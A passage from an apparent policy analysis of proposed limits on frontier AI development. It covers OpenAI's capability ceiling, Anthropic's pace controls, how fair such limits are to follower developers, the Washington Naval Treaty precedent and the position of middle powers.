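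| Middle-power project | Any developer | The coalition's members and American chip suppliers |

### Whether followers would accept limits

On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits on frontier development. OpenAI wants developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

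Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic is already delaying its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

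A developer a year behind could catch up with the leaders under a fixed ceiling, but would stay a year behind under a speed limit that applied equally to everyone. States that are behind should therefore prefer a ceiling, while the leaders have an interest in a speed limit. Exempting followers from the speed limit would be fairer, but a follower that reached a dangerous capability should still have to prove its safeguards, because another developer's success is little evidence that the follower is secure.

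The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent for limits that keep some countries ahead of others. It allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this ratio but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

A middle-power project would also have to reconsider open weights. Once a developer publishes a model just below a threshold, anyone can train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies, even under a later agreement. Perplexity might not reflect the improvement, because post-training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A project that wanted to respect the limits would probably have to keep its strongest models closed, giving up some of the openness that makes European cooperation easier.

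Middle powers would give up almost nothing by accepting a ceiling now, since none of their models is near it. Agreement would become harder once a coalition had spent tens of billions on a model that was about to reach it. But their leaders seem to favor moving faster. Two days after the American proposals, President Macron said that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate and could win the race, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

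Amodei's September plan gives democratic governments a part in setting the pace, so middle powers could negotiate before they had a frontier developer. They would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to models below the ceiling and for their own evaluators inside American companies. Without such terms, a ceiling that Washington enforced through export controls could look to them much like the order that cut off Fable 5.
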